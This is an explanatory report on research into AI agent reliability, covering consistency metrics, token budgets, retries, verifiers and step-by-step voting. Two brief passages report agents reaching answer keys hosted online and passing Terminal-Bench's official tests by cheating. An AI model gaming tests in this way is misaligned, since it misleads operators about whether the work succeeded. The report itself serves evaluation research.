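The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They answered the 165 questions in a public part of GAIA, which require browsing the web and working with files and code. They also handled airline customers in τ-bench. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the study used the remaining 26. Its design called for five runs of each task.

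The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. A question about France's capital became "need the population of the capital city where eiffel tower is". They also renamed fields and changed date formats in the tools. In separate runs, they injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20% of tool calls.

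According to the paper's pseudocode, the program that injects faults into 20% of calls also retries each failed call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. About 10.5% of faults remain after all three retries, so only around 2.1% of calls would return a failure to the agent. This may help explain why most models scored close to 1 for robustness to faults.

### Accuracy and overall reliability

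The study's dashboard, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, includes newer models and corrections made since the preprint. The table compares three pairs of models on GAIA, each pair from a single product line, using values from the leaderboard's *Benchmark* page.

| Model and release date | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Robustness to rewording | Overall reliability |
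| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, April 2025 | 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 52.5% | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 33.2% | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
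| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.79 |

Accuracy rose by 24 to 33 percentage points in these pairs, and overall reliability rose by 0.04 to 0.10. On τ-bench, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Provider* page for Google shows that overall reliability rose from 0.72 to 0.86 for the two Flash models and from 0.81 to 0.86 for the two Pro models. Rabanser and colleagues found moderate gains on τ-bench but barely any on GAIA. They suggest that τ-bench's fixed tools make it easier for an agent to behave consistently, while GAIA's open web gives it more ways to fail.

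They also write on the tracker that GPT-5.5 is no more reliable on GAIA than its predecessors. That doesn't fit GPT-5.2's score of 0.72 in the table. They also tested GPT-5.2 at a higher reasoning setting, so they may be comparing GPT-5.5 with that version.

Gains in accuracy and reliability are hard to compare because the two scales have different starting points. The agent with the lowest accuracy, 16.7% averaged over both benchmarks, still had a robustness score of 0.92, so a third of its overall reliability score had almost no room to improve. One fairer comparison is how much of the gap to a perfect score the newer models closed. Averaged over both benchmarks, the newer models in the table made 45–58% fewer errors than the older ones, and their shortfall in reliability was 20–44% smaller. Reliability still improved more slowly, but the difference is much smaller than the raw scores suggest.

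A high overall score also doesn't make an agent useful. One agent answered only 25.7% of the questions on GAIA correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 76.2%, yet both had an overall reliability of 0.82. The first agent failed many of the same questions every time, and repeated failure raises the consistency score as much as repeated success. Operators therefore need to read the overall score together with accuracy.

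### Better calibration, but few useful warnings

The newer models estimated their own success more realistically. Calibration on GAIA improved in all three pairs. On τ-bench, it rose from 0.728 for GPT-5.2 to 0.890 for GPT-5.5, according to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

Discrimination on GAIA fell in all three pairs. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most accurate agent, scored only 0.57, so its confidence was hardly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong. Operators who want to send doubtful results to a person need good discrimination more than good calibration. On τ-bench, discrimination improved from 0.567 for GPT-5.2 to 0.720 for GPT-5.5. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the simulated customer's reactions may help the agent tell whether it has succeeded.

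Rewording a question hurt performance much more than faulty tools did. When the instructions contained typos and abbreviations, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about a third of its accuracy on GAIA, and Gemini 3.5 Flash lost an eighth. The researchers think the effect is larger on GAIA than on τ-bench because a slightly different reading of a question can start a completely different web search, whereas only a few sequences of actions are valid in τ-bench.

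Newer models also broke fewer rules, though not in every case. On τ-bench, the safety score rose from 0.90 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.99 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The published violation rates work out to 4 of 78 runs for GPT-5.2 and 5 of 78 for GPT-5.5, too few violations to tell the two models apart. Across all models, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but GPT-5.5's averaged 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high. GPT-4o, a much older model than the newest ones it was judging, made these judgements, and the researchers list using a model as judge among the study's limitations.

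### Why consistency hardly improved

GPT-5.5 answered almost twice as many GAIA questions correctly as GPT-5.2, but its outcome consistency was only 0.02 higher. A score of 0.60 from five runs means that between 42% and 63% of the questions were answered correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others. The share is 42% if all of these questions split three to two, and 63% if they all split four to one. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored 0.84, the range is 17% to 25%.

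The two Gemini pairs improved more, by 0.10 and 0.11, but higher accuracy explains much of this gain. An agent that succeeds on nearly every task has little room to be inconsistent. If every task had the same chance of success p, and five runs of it were independent, the expected outcome consistency would be

1 − 3.2p(1 − p)

Differences in difficulty between tasks can only raise this value, so it is the lowest that one would expect at a given accuracy.

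| Agent on GAIA | Accuracy | Lowest expected outcome consistency | Measured outcome consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 66% of the way from its lowest expected score to 1, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 70% of the way. GPT-5.2 reached 41% and GPT-5.5 reached 47%. This supports the researchers' conclusion that consistency has improved little, even though the scores of the two Gemini lines rose noticeably.

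The τ-bench sample is too small to settle the matter. The published figures for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 correspond to three runs of each task instead of five, with mixed results on 6 of the 26 tasks for GPT-5.2 and 5 for GPT-5.5. The increase in outcome consistency from 0.795 to 0.829 therefore reflects a difference of one task.

Agents were better at choosing the same kinds of actions on each run than at taking them in the same order. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for the mix of actions and 0.53 for their order. Its use of resources also varied a lot on GAIA, where it scored 0.61 for consistency, compared with 0.84 on τ-bench. An unstable order makes an agent's work harder to audit but does not necessarily make the result worse. Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving out the order metric where flexibility is useful.

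The temperature settings may have made newer models look less consistent than they are. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero wherever they could, though runs can still differ at that setting because of the serving system. Most of the newer models in the study are reasoning models, which don't let users change the temperature, so they ran at their providers' default settings. Some of their variation may come from random sampling that the older models didn't have.

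### Model size, reasoning and consistency

Larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer, but smaller ones were often at least as consistent. Among Google's models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro both had an outcome consistency of 0.73 on GAIA, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.84 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.83. Averaged over both benchmarks, the Flash model led by 0.04 in each pair. Google doesn't publish the models' parameter counts, and Gemini 3.5 Flash is three months newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the comparison is weak evidence of the effect of size alone.

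The researchers' explanation, repeated in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, is that larger models vary more from run to run because they know more ways to solve a problem. If so, their actions should also vary more, but in the Google pairs they didn't. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more consistent than 2.5 Flash in both the mix and the order of its actions on GAIA, and the two newer models had almost equal consistency scores.

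Some weak models are consistent because they usually fail. The least accurate agent on GAIA got 12.9% of the questions right and had an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same as Gemini 3.5 Flash. Even if its successes were spread randomly over all the questions, its expected consistency at that accuracy would be at least 0.64. These results are compatible with the running-sum experiment, in which larger models completed longer runs, because a larger model can succeed more often and still solve many tasks only sometimes.

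Reasoning models were more reliable on average than non-reasoning models, though their reliability improved less than their accuracy. They had no significant advantage in predictability on GAIA or in consistency on τ-bench. The study can't show how much of their advantage comes from longer thinking, because most of them are also newer. GPT-5.2 is the only model the researchers tested at two reasoning settings.

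### Whether errors become more random as models grow

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), a study from Anthropic, asks how errors change as models become more capable and tasks more complex. It separates a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

On a multiple-choice question, bias is the tendency to pick one particular wrong answer, and variance is the tendency to pick different answers on different runs. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. Failures look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal when bias causes most of them, and more like industrial accidents when variance does.

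The title refers to a 2023 theory by Sohl-Dickstein that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently. In a synthetic environment, variance made up a growing share of the error as model size increased, and eventually most of it. For a developer who chooses a larger model, this would mean that a larger share of the remaining mistakes are unpredictable.

It doesn't follow that larger models vary more from run to run. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p, and each wrong answer counts as an error of 1, then bias² is (1 − p)², variance is p(1 − p), and their sum is 1 − p. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by this sum, which equals p.

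| Chance of a correct answer | Total error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence | Expected share of runs that disagree with the usual answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 20% | 20% |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% | 20% |

The better model in this example has four times the error-incoherence of the weaker one because its systematic errors have mostly disappeared, while its answers vary exactly as much. The two models would be equally consistent on the Princeton metric. The synthetic result is therefore compatible with larger models being more consistent, less consistent or about the same.

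The distinction still affects what a developer should pay for next. A majority vote over several runs would help the model that is right 80% of the time, but it would make the other model wrong nearly every time.

### Whether high accuracy makes reliability scores unnecessary

Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that good enough models will be reliable anyway. They agree that an agent that succeeds every time is perfectly consistent, and that it can be perfectly calibrated by always reporting full confidence. But they reply that current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep creating harder benchmarks. Two agents with the same imperfect accuracy can fail in very different ways.

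The GAIA results support this. Four agents had accuracies between 30.8% and 34.4%, but their outcome consistency ranged from 0.58 to 0.73. Over five runs per question, the least consistent agent had mixed results on at least 44% of questions, and the most consistent on at most 42%. The objection becomes stronger as accuracy rises, because the formula's lowest expected value for outcome consistency rises too, to 0.85 at 95% accuracy and 0.97 at 99%. Even then, accuracy under test conditions doesn't show how an agent will handle a reworded request.

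### How much the results depend on the test set-up

Two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and mistakes in a benchmark can change the scores as much as a new model does. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall reliability was 0.74 on the original τ-bench airline tasks and 0.81 on the 26 corrected tasks. That difference is larger than the one between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the corrected tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictability also rose, from 0.56 to 0.78. An agent that solves a task correctly looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

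An error in the preprint's outcome-consistency formula gave every task with mixed results a score of 0, even if four of five runs agreed. Under that formula, GPT-5.5 would have scored between 0.37 and 0.58 on GAIA instead of 0.60. *New Paper*, an article about the preprint, reported only modest gains in reliability over 18 months and 500 benchmark runs. The researchers say the general trend still holds with the corrected formula and the newer models.

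Each benchmark also had only one scaffold, and a different one could have produced different reliability scores. Before the final version, the GAIA scaffold let agents find the correct answers in a file or on websites that host the benchmark, and a missing software component made them fail every task that involved an Excel spreadsheet. In the corrected data, GPT-5.2 kept only 62% of its accuracy on GAIA when tools were faulty, while every other agent kept at least 95%. With a single scaffold, it is impossible to tell whether the model handles errors badly or just works poorly with that scaffold.

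## Larger token budgets, retries and checks on the answer

Rabanser and colleagues compared models under fixed test conditions. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also varied how much computation a model could use on a task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, they gave models millions of tokens per run and let them submit many answers.

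### Budgets of millions of tokens

The main experiment tested three models from Anthropic's Claude Opus line and three from OpenAI's GPT-5 line, released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six used the same scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-Bench Pro (repairing real software), FrontierMath (research-level mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and HealthBench (medical conversations). Earlier data on two sets of hacking tasks brought the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks.

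The researchers combined three measures. They raised the token budget to between 5 and 30 million tokens per run on the main benchmarks. They used context compaction, which replaces the model's earlier turns with its own summary of them once the context passes 130,000 tokens. They also let the model submit up to 999 answers per run, although a separate model ended the run after three equivalent answers in a row. In half the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, while in the rest it received only confirmation that the program had saved its answer.

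The table shows gains in percentage points, averaged across the six models, except that the HealthBench gain from a larger budget is in points on the benchmark's own scale.

| Benchmark | Usual budget and tested budget, in tokens | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from resubmitting without feedback | Gain from resubmitting with feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million, 10 million | 1.3 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
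| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million, 30 million | 0.3 | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million, 10 million | 11.7 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000, 5 million | 11.9 | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| HealthBench | 16,000, 10 million | 0.3 | 12.7 | 15.7 |

These gains overlap because resubmitting also uses tokens, so they can't be summed. Compaction was active in every run, so the experiment can't show what it contributed. The FrontierMath figures come from only 12 tasks.

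Larger budgets made little difference on the two software benchmarks, whose usual budgets are already large. But on a set of 71 hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens per run. Extra tokens also can't help a model that keeps giving equivalent answers, which is how at least 92% of runs without feedback ended on four of the five main benchmarks. Terminal-Bench was the only one where a large share of runs, about a third, used up the budget.

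The gains from resubmitting without feedback are less useful than they look, because a run counted as successful if any of its answers was correct, and an operator who receives several different answers doesn't know which one to use. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks, and most of all on HealthBench, where models reached a correct answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models that found a correct solution kept it.

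Telling the model whether its answer is correct gives it a perfect verifier. This feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where such a verifier is least realistic because nobody has an answer key for a new expert question.

### Newer models make better use of long runs

Newer models gained more from larger token budgets. As budgets grew on FrontierMath, Opus 4 and GPT-5 stopped improving early, while later models generally kept improving. A developer who switches to a newer model but keeps the old token limit may therefore miss part of the improvement. Later releases also solved harder tasks on every benchmark tested for this, and on all but HealthBench they succeeded in a larger share of runs on the tasks they could solve.

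The higher success rate on solvable tasks is compatible with the small gains in consistency that Rabanser and colleagues found. By their measure, a model that succeeds in 80% of runs is no more consistent than one that succeeds in 20%.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget, and counted the ten as a success if any one of them succeeded. The ten runs did much better on Humanity's Last Exam (61% versus 42%) and HealthBench (78% versus 50%), but only 3 to 6 points better on the other three benchmarks. The advantage tended to be smaller for newer models on all five benchmarks. Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long run on both FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench.

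Splitting the budget across several runs works only if each run has enough tokens to finish the job. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten runs beat one long run only when the total was at least 23 million tokens, or 2.3 million each. On HealthBench, about 2,300 tokens each were enough. For long agent tasks, an operator with a recent model should usually let one run continue before starting several.

### Higher reasoning effort

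In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) found much less benefit from asking a model to think longer before each action. Their study covered nine benchmarks in 21,730 agent runs and cost about $40,000. They compared a higher reasoning setting with a lower one or no reasoning in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. The higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21.

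According to the paper's abstract, higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but the 21 cases out of 36 include ties. If the setting made no difference and each comparison were a coin toss, the lower setting would still come out ahead in 21 or more about one time in five. So the result is better evidence that higher effort didn't reliably help than that it did harm.

Kapoor and colleagues' result is also compatible with the gains from larger budgets. In their comparison, Anthropic's models could use 4,096 tokens for thinking at the higher setting. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 16,000 per call in every run and varied the length of the whole run. During a run, an agent can execute code, read the error message and try again. The two studies also used different models. Kapoor and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and o4-mini, all from 2025.

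On three of the benchmarks, agents that used tools to check their results, for example by writing tests, were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. The checks may not have caused the success, because an agent that is close to a solution has more to check than one that is far from it.

### What checks added to one company's agent

The company Leni measured the effect of checks in its own product, an AI business analyst. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) divides the product's advantage over a bare model among its scaffold, its small specialist models and its verification loops. Dastidar is Leni's founder and chief executive, and no independent team has replicated the results. The company has published its run records, including unfavourable ones, but not its specialist models.

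In Leni's spreadsheet check, Claude Opus 4.6 edits a workbook using software that writes formulas but doesn't calculate them. LibreOffice, an ordinary office program, then calculates every formula. A model with about 4 billion parameters, which Leni trained for this job, compares the results with the task. If it flags a problem, Opus attempts a repair and the small model checks again, for at most two rounds.

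| Benchmark | Model alone | With prompts, scaffold and routing | With verification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpreadsheetBench Verified (400 tasks) | 80.25% | 89.75% | 91.25% |
| GAIA (165 questions) | about 60% | about 74% | 75.2% |
| BullshitBench (100 questions with invented premises) | 87% | not measured separately | 97% |

Most of the improvement on the first two benchmarks came before verification. The exact split is uncertain because the 80.25% comes from a public leaderboard entry with a three-line prompt, and the earlier GAIA figures are internal estimates. On BullshitBench, a specialist model sorts a question's claims into valid and invalid before the agent answers, so the check can't be separated from the scaffold. A system that rejected every unusual question would also do well on this benchmark, but Leni's agent rejected none of 100 legitimate expert questions in a separate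 test.

The spreadsheet check ran on 397 tasks, 40 of which contained errors. The small model flagged eight of the 40 and no correct workbook, and Opus repaired six of the eight. Dastidar describes the effect of such a check with this formula:

new accuracy = p(1 − ab) + (1 − p)cr

Here p is the accuracy before the check, c is the share of errors the check catches, and r is the share of caught errors that the agent repairs. The share of correct results that the check wrongly flags is a, and the share of those that the agent then damages is b. Leni's check had c = 20%, r = 75% and no observed false alarms, so accuracy rose from 89.9% to 91.4% on these 397 tasks.

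By the same formula, better detection would help more than better repair. If the check caught all 40 errors and Opus still repaired three quarters of them, 24 more tasks would succeed, a gain of 6 percentage points. Repairing every error the check already catches would add only two successes. Dastidar estimates that better detection could add up to 8 points, but this assumes that Opus would repair every error.

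Opus did worse when it checked its own work. It rescued two spreadsheets instead of six, and the rejection rate on BullshitBench fell by 4 to 5 points. Dastidar suggests that a model tends to rationalise what it has just produced. But a difference of four spreadsheets in single runs is weak evidence, and Leni didn't test an unrelated large model as the checker. The small model's advantage could therefore come from its independence or from its special training. The company estimates that the small model costs about a tenth as much per call.

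Leni's GAIA results also show how easily retries can inflate a score. The company earlier reported 77.6%, but that figure mixed single attempts with the best of several. Counting one attempt per question gives 75.2%, while counting a success in any stored run gives 83.0%. Customers would get the full benefit of the extra runs only if a perfect verifier picked out a correct answer whenever there was one.

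### Why an imperfect verifier limits retries

Leni's verifier approved 389 workbooks, and 91.8% of them were correct, compared with 89.9% of all workbooks. Approval was weak evidence that a workbook was correct, because the verifier passed 32 of the 40 faulty ones.

Suppose that a share p of an agent's attempts is right, and that a verifier passes every right attempt and a share f of the wrong ones. The agent keeps trying until the verifier accepts something. Each attempt produces an accepted right answer with probability p and an accepted wrong answer with probability (1 − p)f. Otherwise the agent starts again with the same odds. The accepted answer is therefore right with probability

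p / (p + (1 − p)f)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. More attempts make the agent more likely to deliver an answer, but they don't make that answer more likely to be right. On average, the agent needs 1/(p + (1 − p)f) attempts to deliver an answer.

| Attempts that are right | Average number of attempts, f = 10% | Accepted answers that are right, f = 10% | Chance that ten accepted answers are all right, f = 10% | Accepted answers that are right, f = 1% |
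| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 3.6 | 71% | 3% | 96% |
| 40% | 2.2 | 87% | 25% | 98.5% |
| 60% | 1.6 | 94% | 52% | 99.3% |
| 80% | 1.2 | 98% | 78% | 99.8% |

The fourth column matters when an agent's later work depends on ten accepted results. In that case, the weakest model is almost certain to fail, even with a verifier that looks adequate for one answer.

A developer can use the same formula to compare a stronger model with a better verifier. The odds that an accepted answer is right are p/(1 − p) divided by f. Using a stronger model to raise p from 20% to 60% multiplies those odds by six. Using a better verifier to cut f from 10% to 1.7% has about the same effect on accuracy, though the weaker model will still need more attempts.

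Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, made this argument and tested it on short programming tasks. They used each task's original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to find out which accepted programs were correct. One program that should have returned the positive numbers from a list turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

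Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Some of these models couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. Retries can't close the gap whenever the stronger model's first attempt is right more often than the weaker model's accepted answers. In the table's first row, for example, 71% of the weaker model's accepted answers are right, so a model that is right 75% of the time without a verifier does better.

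The problem is worse when tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time on half its tasks and 2% on the other half, and the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers. If the agent tries each task once, 89% of accepted answers are right. If it retries every task until the verifier accepts an answer, only 58% are, because most of the extra acceptances come from the hard tasks. Stroebl and colleagues observed the same pattern. Wrong acceptances rose much faster for some models than for others, and they couldn't explain why.

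They then gave each correct program a value of 1 and each accepted wrong program a penalty of 4. The best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even if computation was free. With a high enough penalty, the best choice was to make no attempts. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact limits are out of date, but an operator can repeat the calculation for any model and verifier.

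### What a stronger model is worth

A weak model needs more retries per accepted answer, which offsets some of the savings from its lower price per attempt. At $1 per attempt, the agent in the table's first row spends $3.57 per accepted answer. An agent that is right 60% of the time would spend the same at $2.29 per attempt. This comparison undervalues the stronger agent, because more of its accepted answers are right.

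It is better to compare the cost per correct answer. An agent needs 1/p attempts for each correct answer it delivers, which is 5 attempts at 20% and 1.67 at 60%. On computation alone, the stronger model is worth three times the price. Checks and mistakes add to this. Let c₁ and c₂ be the cost per attempt of the weaker and stronger models, v the cost of one check, L the loss from one accepted wrong answer, and R the ratio of the two success rates. For each correct answer, an agent pays for 1/p attempts and checks and delivers (1 − p)f/p wrong answers. Setting the total costs of the two models equal gives the highest price worth paying for the stronger one:

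c₂ = R × c₁ + (R − 1)(v + f × L)

With success rates of 20% and 60%, R is 3. Suppose the weaker model costs $1 per attempt, a check costs $0.50 and the verifier passes 10% of wrong answers.

| Loss from one accepted wrong answer | Highest price worth paying per attempt with the stronger model |
| --- | --- |
| $0 | $4 |
| $10 | $6 |
| $50 | $14 |
| $500 | $104 |

A better verifier reduces the premium because f multiplies the loss. The formula assumes that f is the same for both models. If the weaker model's mistakes get past the verifier more often, as they did in the programming experiment, the stronger model is worth more than the formula gives.

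A model's price does not reliably predict R, however. Kapoor and colleagues found that the most expensive model they tested offered the best accuracy for its cost on only one of nine benchmarks. An operator therefore has to measure success rates on the actual tasks.

In *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?*, Simhadri (2026) measured the cost per correct answer for several run-time methods on three benchmarks, using only Gemini 2.5 Flash. HotPotQA requires an agent to combine facts from different documents, FEVER to check claims against evidence, and GSM8K to solve school mathematics problems with little use of tools.

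| Method | HotPotQA: accuracy and tokens per correct answer | FEVER: accuracy and tokens per correct answer | GSM8K: accuracy and tokens per correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt | 38.3%, 24,000 | 62.2%, 5,700 | 75.7%, 4,900 |
| One attempt, then a revision of the answer | 39.2%, 31,700 | 63.7%, 9,500 | 85.9%, 5,500 |
| Majority vote over three attempts | 44.4%, 63,100 | 63.3%, 17,100 | 79.2%, 14,400 |
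| Up to seven attempts with criticism | 46.0%, 101,300 | 78.4%, 24,000 | 84.7%, 6,700 |

Every addition increased the number of tokens used per correct answer. On HotPotQA, retries with criticism used about 486,000 extra tokens for each extra correct answer, about 20 times the average for a correct answer from a single attempt. They are worthwhile there only if solving one of the harder questions justifies using that many tokens. On GSM8K, revising the answer used only about 10,000 tokens per extra correct answer.

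The retry figures are also too favourable, because the program stopped each series of attempts as soon as an answer matched the answer key, which an operator wouldn't have. A real verifier would sometimes stop at a wrong answer and sometimes continue past a right one.

### Models as verifiers for agents

Most agent tasks lack good tests, so researchers have tried using models to choose among finished runs. Choosing the best of several runs is easier than deciding whether any of them is good enough. A selector always picks a run, even when every run has failed, and its success rate doesn't measure how many wrong results it would accept if it judged each one separately.

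An ordinary model judge gives each run a whole-number score. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* that 27% of comparisons scored this way ended in a tie. They instead averaged all possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. With 20 score levels, the judge preferred a successful run to a failed one 77.5% of the time, up from 73.1% with the coarsest scale. Combining three criteria raised this to 78.3%.

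A judge with 78% accuracy gains only part of the benefit of a second attempt. If an agent succeeds 60% of the time and makes two independent attempts, at least one succeeds in 84% of cases. If the judge picks the right run 78% of the time when only one succeeds, it would select a successful run in 73% of cases. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the full method reached 86.5%, while Kwok and colleagues calculate that a perfect selector with access to all runs on the public leaderboard would reach 98.9%.

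A verifier can do better if it inspects the finished work as well as the record of the run. The verifier in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the task's requirements without seeing the agent's own account, then runs programs and examines files to check whether the work meets them. It reports a result as unverified if it can't complete a check.

They compared it with the method of Kwok and colleagues on five recorded runs of each of 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1. All five runs succeeded on 50 tasks and all five failed on three, so the choice of run mattered only for the other 36. With the same underlying model, the verifier that inspected the work picked a successful run on 30 of these tasks, and the verifier that only read the record did so on 24. The best published version of the older method, which uses a different model, did so on about 28. Including the 50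 tasks on which every run succeeded, the totals were 80, 74 and about 78, out of a possible 86.

The figure of 80 is somewhat generous, because Sun and colleagues counted a tie for first place as a success if any of the tied runs was correct, while a user would have to pick one. But the verifier caught some runs that had passed the benchmark's official tests by cheating, so those tests can accept wrong results too.

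A small verifier can outperform a much larger one. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters trained on records of failed runs with notes on what went wrong. When each model chose from the same set of runs, Scout reached 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, while the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 84.3% and 75.8%. Scout's lead was greater on Terminal-Bench, and most of its training runs came from that kind of work. An operator with many records of similar failures may therefore get more from training a small verifier than from renting a large general one.

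## A million steps without an error by voting on each step

A verifier that judges finished runs can't stop an early mistake from spoiling everything after it. An agent can instead answer each step several times and move on only when enough of the answers agree. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) describe MAKER, a system that used this method to get more than a million correct moves in a row from a small, cheap model.

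### One call for each move

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* used the puzzle to test reasoning models. According to Meyerson and colleagues, the models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks (six disks take 63 moves), and with more disks their success rate soon fell to zero.

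MAKER makes a separate call to the model for every move. The prompt contains the rules, the current position of the disks, the previous move and a complete strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. The model replies with its move and the new position. A program passes these to the next call and leaves out the rest of the reply, so the context is as short at the millionth move as at the first, and it contains no earlier mistakes unless the program has accepted a wrong position.

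For each move, the system samples replies until one answer has k more votes than any other. With k = 3, the system accepts an answer if the first three replies agree. If one of them differs, the leading answer needs at least two more votes. Two replies count as the same answer only if both the move and the new position match exactly.

The system also throws out suspicious replies before counting votes, a step Meyerson and colleagues call red-flagging. It discards any reply that runs past 750 tokens or breaks the required format, for example by leaving a disk out of the new position. The system doesn't try to repair badly formatted replies because the researchers had noticed that they often came from confused reasoning.

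### How large a lead the vote needs

Let p be the probability that a single reply is right, and suppose that all wrong replies agree with each other, which is the worst case. Every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead has a mirror image that ends with the wrong answer k votes ahead. The mirror image is ((1 − p)/p)^k times as likely, because k more of its votes are wrong than right. The vote therefore picks the right answer with probability

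1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

At 99% accuracy, the odds in favour of the right answer are 99 to 1 with a single reply, 9,801 to 1 with a lead of two and about 970,000 to 1 with a lead of three. Raising this probability to the power s gives the chance of getting all s steps right. The smallest lead that reaches a target t for the whole task is

k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p), rounded up

The required lead in votes grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. To have a 95% chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks without an error, a model with 99.8% accuracy per step needs a lead of three. For the 64 disks in the legend about the puzzle, which take 1.8 × 10^19 moves, it would need a lead of eight.

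When the vote almost always picks the right answer, each step takes about k/(2p − 1) replies on average. The table applies both formulas to the 20-disk puzzle with a 95% target. Its last column gives the price per call at which each model's total cost would match that of the 90% model.

| Accuracy per call | Lead needed | Average replies per move | Break-even price per call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
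| 60% | 42 | 210 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 99.99% | 2 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

With voting, raising accuracy from 90% to 99.9% cuts the error rate a hundredfold but justifies paying only about 3.3 times as much per call. Without voting, the same improvement would make the 50% horizon about a hundred times longer, which is still far too short for this puzzle. A model that answered each move only once would need an error rate of about one in 20 million to have a 95% chance of solving it. Voting makes high accuracy much less valuable, but only once the model already gets a large majority of moves right. At 60% accuracy, voting requires a very large number of replies.

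### Why voting on whole outputs adds so little

A call could also produce m moves at once, with the system voting on the whole batch. The total cost is then approximately

price of one move × s × k / (p^(m−1) × (2p − 1))

The cost rises exponentially with m because of the term p^(m−1). At 99% accuracy per move, batches of ten moves cost about 9% more than single moves, batches of 100 cost twice as much, and batches of 1,000 cost about 17,000 times as much. Each added move lowers the chance that a reply gets every move right, so the system has to sample more replies to find answers that match.

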